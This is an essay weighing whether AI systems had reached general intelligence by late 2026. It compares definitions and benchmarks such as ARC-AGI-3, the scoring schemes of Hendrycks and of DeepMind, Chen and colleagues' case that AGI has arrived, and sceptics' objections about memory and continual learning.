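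Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2 as some support for the coherence score. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on that test, much closer to the coherence score of 24% than to 58%. The match was probably a coincidence, because GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8% on the same test, and a coherence score that high would require nearly perfect long-term storage.

Letting a single zero cancel every other score also holds machines to a stricter standard than people. A blind person who took the same tests would score zero for visual processing, so the geometric mean would put their general intelligence at zero. An ordinary average is fairer to that person but too generous to a system with amnesia. Publishing the whole profile of scores avoids choosing between the two, but doesn't give a yes-or-no answer.

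Psychologists settled on the ten domains before the dispute about AI began. This is an advantage because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, a developer can't pass by picking the abilities its system is good at. The paper adds that the definition requires a system to cover many domains but doesn't require the separate ability to cope with new situations.

### Can tools fill a gap?

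Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a strength to hide a weakness, such as putting weeks of material into a huge context because the model can't store it, or using search to compensate for unreliable recall. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated material, and that a database of facts can't replace a memory of one's own experience.

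In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose instead to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest, and testing the model alone would reveal less about how the system performs in use. They acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They say the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

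Notes and long contexts can make up for much of the storage that current systems lack, but in the published tests they had not made up for the lack of learning. With a saved note, a system can reproduce a phone number two days later, as a person with a notebook would. Learning a job is harder to replace with such tools. On the Continual Learning Bench, even the best system, which had its full history in the context, achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement.

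### Levels, profiles and leftover tasks

In 2023 Google DeepMind published a scale called Levels of AGI, which rates how well a system performs and how general it is. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. DeepMind rated ChatGPT "emerging", the lowest AGI level, which means it performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

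The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 rates a system on ten faculties instead of assigning it a single level. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem-solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Metacognition includes a system's knowledge of its own thinking, so recognising what it doesn't know counts for much more than in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. Testers would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, using private tasks that an outside party had checked.

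A system that fell below the median person on any faculty would have a significant weakness. According to the framework, a system above the median on all ten could match the abilities of at least half the sample. Few people would score above the median on all ten. If the scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would.

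Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems. They say that learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition lack good tests, so their framework can't yet measure two of the weaknesses that matter most to this report.

The ARC Prize Foundation holds that AGI has not arrived as long as anyone can still find tasks that people learn more efficiently than machines. It calls ARC-AGI-3 the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real work also demands. This approach needs no scoring weights and gives no credit for stored knowledge. It also has no fixed endpoint, because the foundation looks for a new set of tasks once systems succeed on the current one, and it is already preparing ARC-AGI-4.

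The rule is also lopsided, because a single kind of task that people learn faster is enough to deny a machine general intelligence, even if the machine learns every other kind faster. Nobody would apply this rule to a person, since everyone is slower than someone else at learning something. The rule makes sense as a test of whether machines can do everything people can, but that is a different question from whether they have general intelligence at all.

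### The case that AGI has arrived

In a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The four researchers work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego. They start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They add that it need not be perfect, work like a human brain or master every subject, since no person knows everything either.

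They point out that people credit one another with general intelligence on the basis of conversation and problem-solving, without a single decisive test. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

- The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. GPT-4.5 passed for human in 73% of its conversations in a Turing test, more often than the real people did.
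- The second is expert performance, such as a gold-medal score at a mathematics olympiad and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields.
- The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve.

In February, Chen and colleagues judged that current systems had met the first two tiers and that general intelligence did not require the third. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is evidence that systems have reached the third tier, at least in mathematics, although a mathematician took part in the proof.

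The philosophy blog Daily Nous reported on the comment in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and included several of Chen and colleagues' replies to objections. On hallucination, they reply that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. A reader countered that a professor can say roughly where their own answers may be wrong, while a model's errors are completely unpredictable. That goes too far, since models can often rank their answers by how likely they are to be right. Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, was right on more than 90% of the difficult questions it chose to answer.

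Their reply about slow learning is weaker. They say a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as a master who took one year. This answers the complaint that models need far more training data than children do, but it doesn't address models' inability to keep learning, because the slower master can still study a new opening this week and play it next week.

Daniel Story, another reader, noticed that Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for bodily skills as bias towards humans, yet their own definition refers to human abilities. They could fix this by limiting the definition to tasks that don't need a body, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Chen and colleagues hold machines to no higher standard than people, and in one respect to a lower one, because they don't require machines to learn a new job over several months and keep getting better at it, as almost any adult can.

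AI companies have made looser claims. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at a September briefing (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He personally thinks "we're there", but OpenAI has not officially called GPT-6 Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*).

OpenAI's charter sets a much higher standard. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes its definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step office work. A few months earlier, the best model had matched paid freelancers on only 16.1% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. These results fall well short of the charter's definition. No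 individual person meets it either, since nobody is better than other people at most kinds of work.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI companies use, also declared that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, published ten criteria and judged that Astra met one or two of them. Brockman wrote that people could date the AGI era from "this model, the last one, or the next one", which makes his claim very hard to prove wrong.

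### Memory as the missing part

Hendrycks and colleagues consider long-term storage perhaps the biggest bottleneck, because a model without it has to relearn its situation in every session. They compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its worst component. Patel made a similar case based on his own experience that models didn't improve with practice as his editors did.

The lack of long-term memory storage explains why an assistant that does excellent work for an hour may do poorly over a year, but it explains less about failures on single freelance projects. GPT-5 would have scored 90 instead of 57 under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues if it lacked only this storage.

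Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tests also demand more than we would expect of a person. In one, the system is given 10 to 20 words and must list them after 48 hours' worth of other experience. It must recall at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of its answers must be correct. Many well-educated adults would probably fail. The researchers concede that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested, not just anyone with a college degree.

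Someone with severe amnesia can no longer form lasting memories but may still reason well. Such a person would struggle to hold most jobs, though few would say they have no general intelligence. Models' lack of lasting memory is therefore a better reason to doubt that they can replace workers than to deny that they are intelligent.

### The case against the approach itself

A third group thinks that better memory would not be enough. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, responding to Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous, argues that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. In principle, a large enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test without being intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and Maudlin thinks taking that into account is good reasoning, not prejudice.

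Maudlin is right that the source of an answer matters, as Chollet's table of game moves also shows. ARC-AGI-3 rules out a simple table, because nobody could fill one in for hidden games. But when another reader asked whether good enough results alone could persuade him, Maudlin said no. On his view, then, the answer depends on how models work inside, not on test scores.

Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* adds that companies design their products to produce the language that people take as evidence of thought. This is a good reason to discount fluent conversation as evidence, including the Turing test in the first tier, but it gives little reason to doubt a proof that a program has checked line by line.

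Other sceptics point out that children learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs, which suggests that the two learn in different ways. After training, though, GPT-6 Astra generally learned new games in fewer moves than the median player. Critics can reply that people bring much less experience to those games. By that standard, a model could fall short however quickly it learned new things, unless it had also been trained on far less data.

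### What each side predicted

Chen and colleagues accuse some sceptics of holding hypotheses that "retreat before each new success". Readers can partly check both sides against the forecasts below.

| Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025: a score of 100% is unlikely within a year | Probably right, though they have published no score for a newer model |
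| ARC Prize, before Astra's results: models will need much more exploration than people even after they can finish the games | Wrong for the leading models on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic: continual learning will have a satisfying solution in 2026 | No published test shows one |
| Patel, December 2025: companies will soon release something they call continual learning, but the human-level kind may take five to ten years | Too early to judge the longer forecast |

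When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Its refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent with that position.

The most widely shared sceptical forecast is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Since then, developers have used more computing power, but they have also rewarded models for correct reasoning and built software that preserves the models' earlier work. The progress of 2026 could count as evidence against the majority if those changes are part of the current approach, but if they are new ideas, the majority may still have been right about scaling alone.
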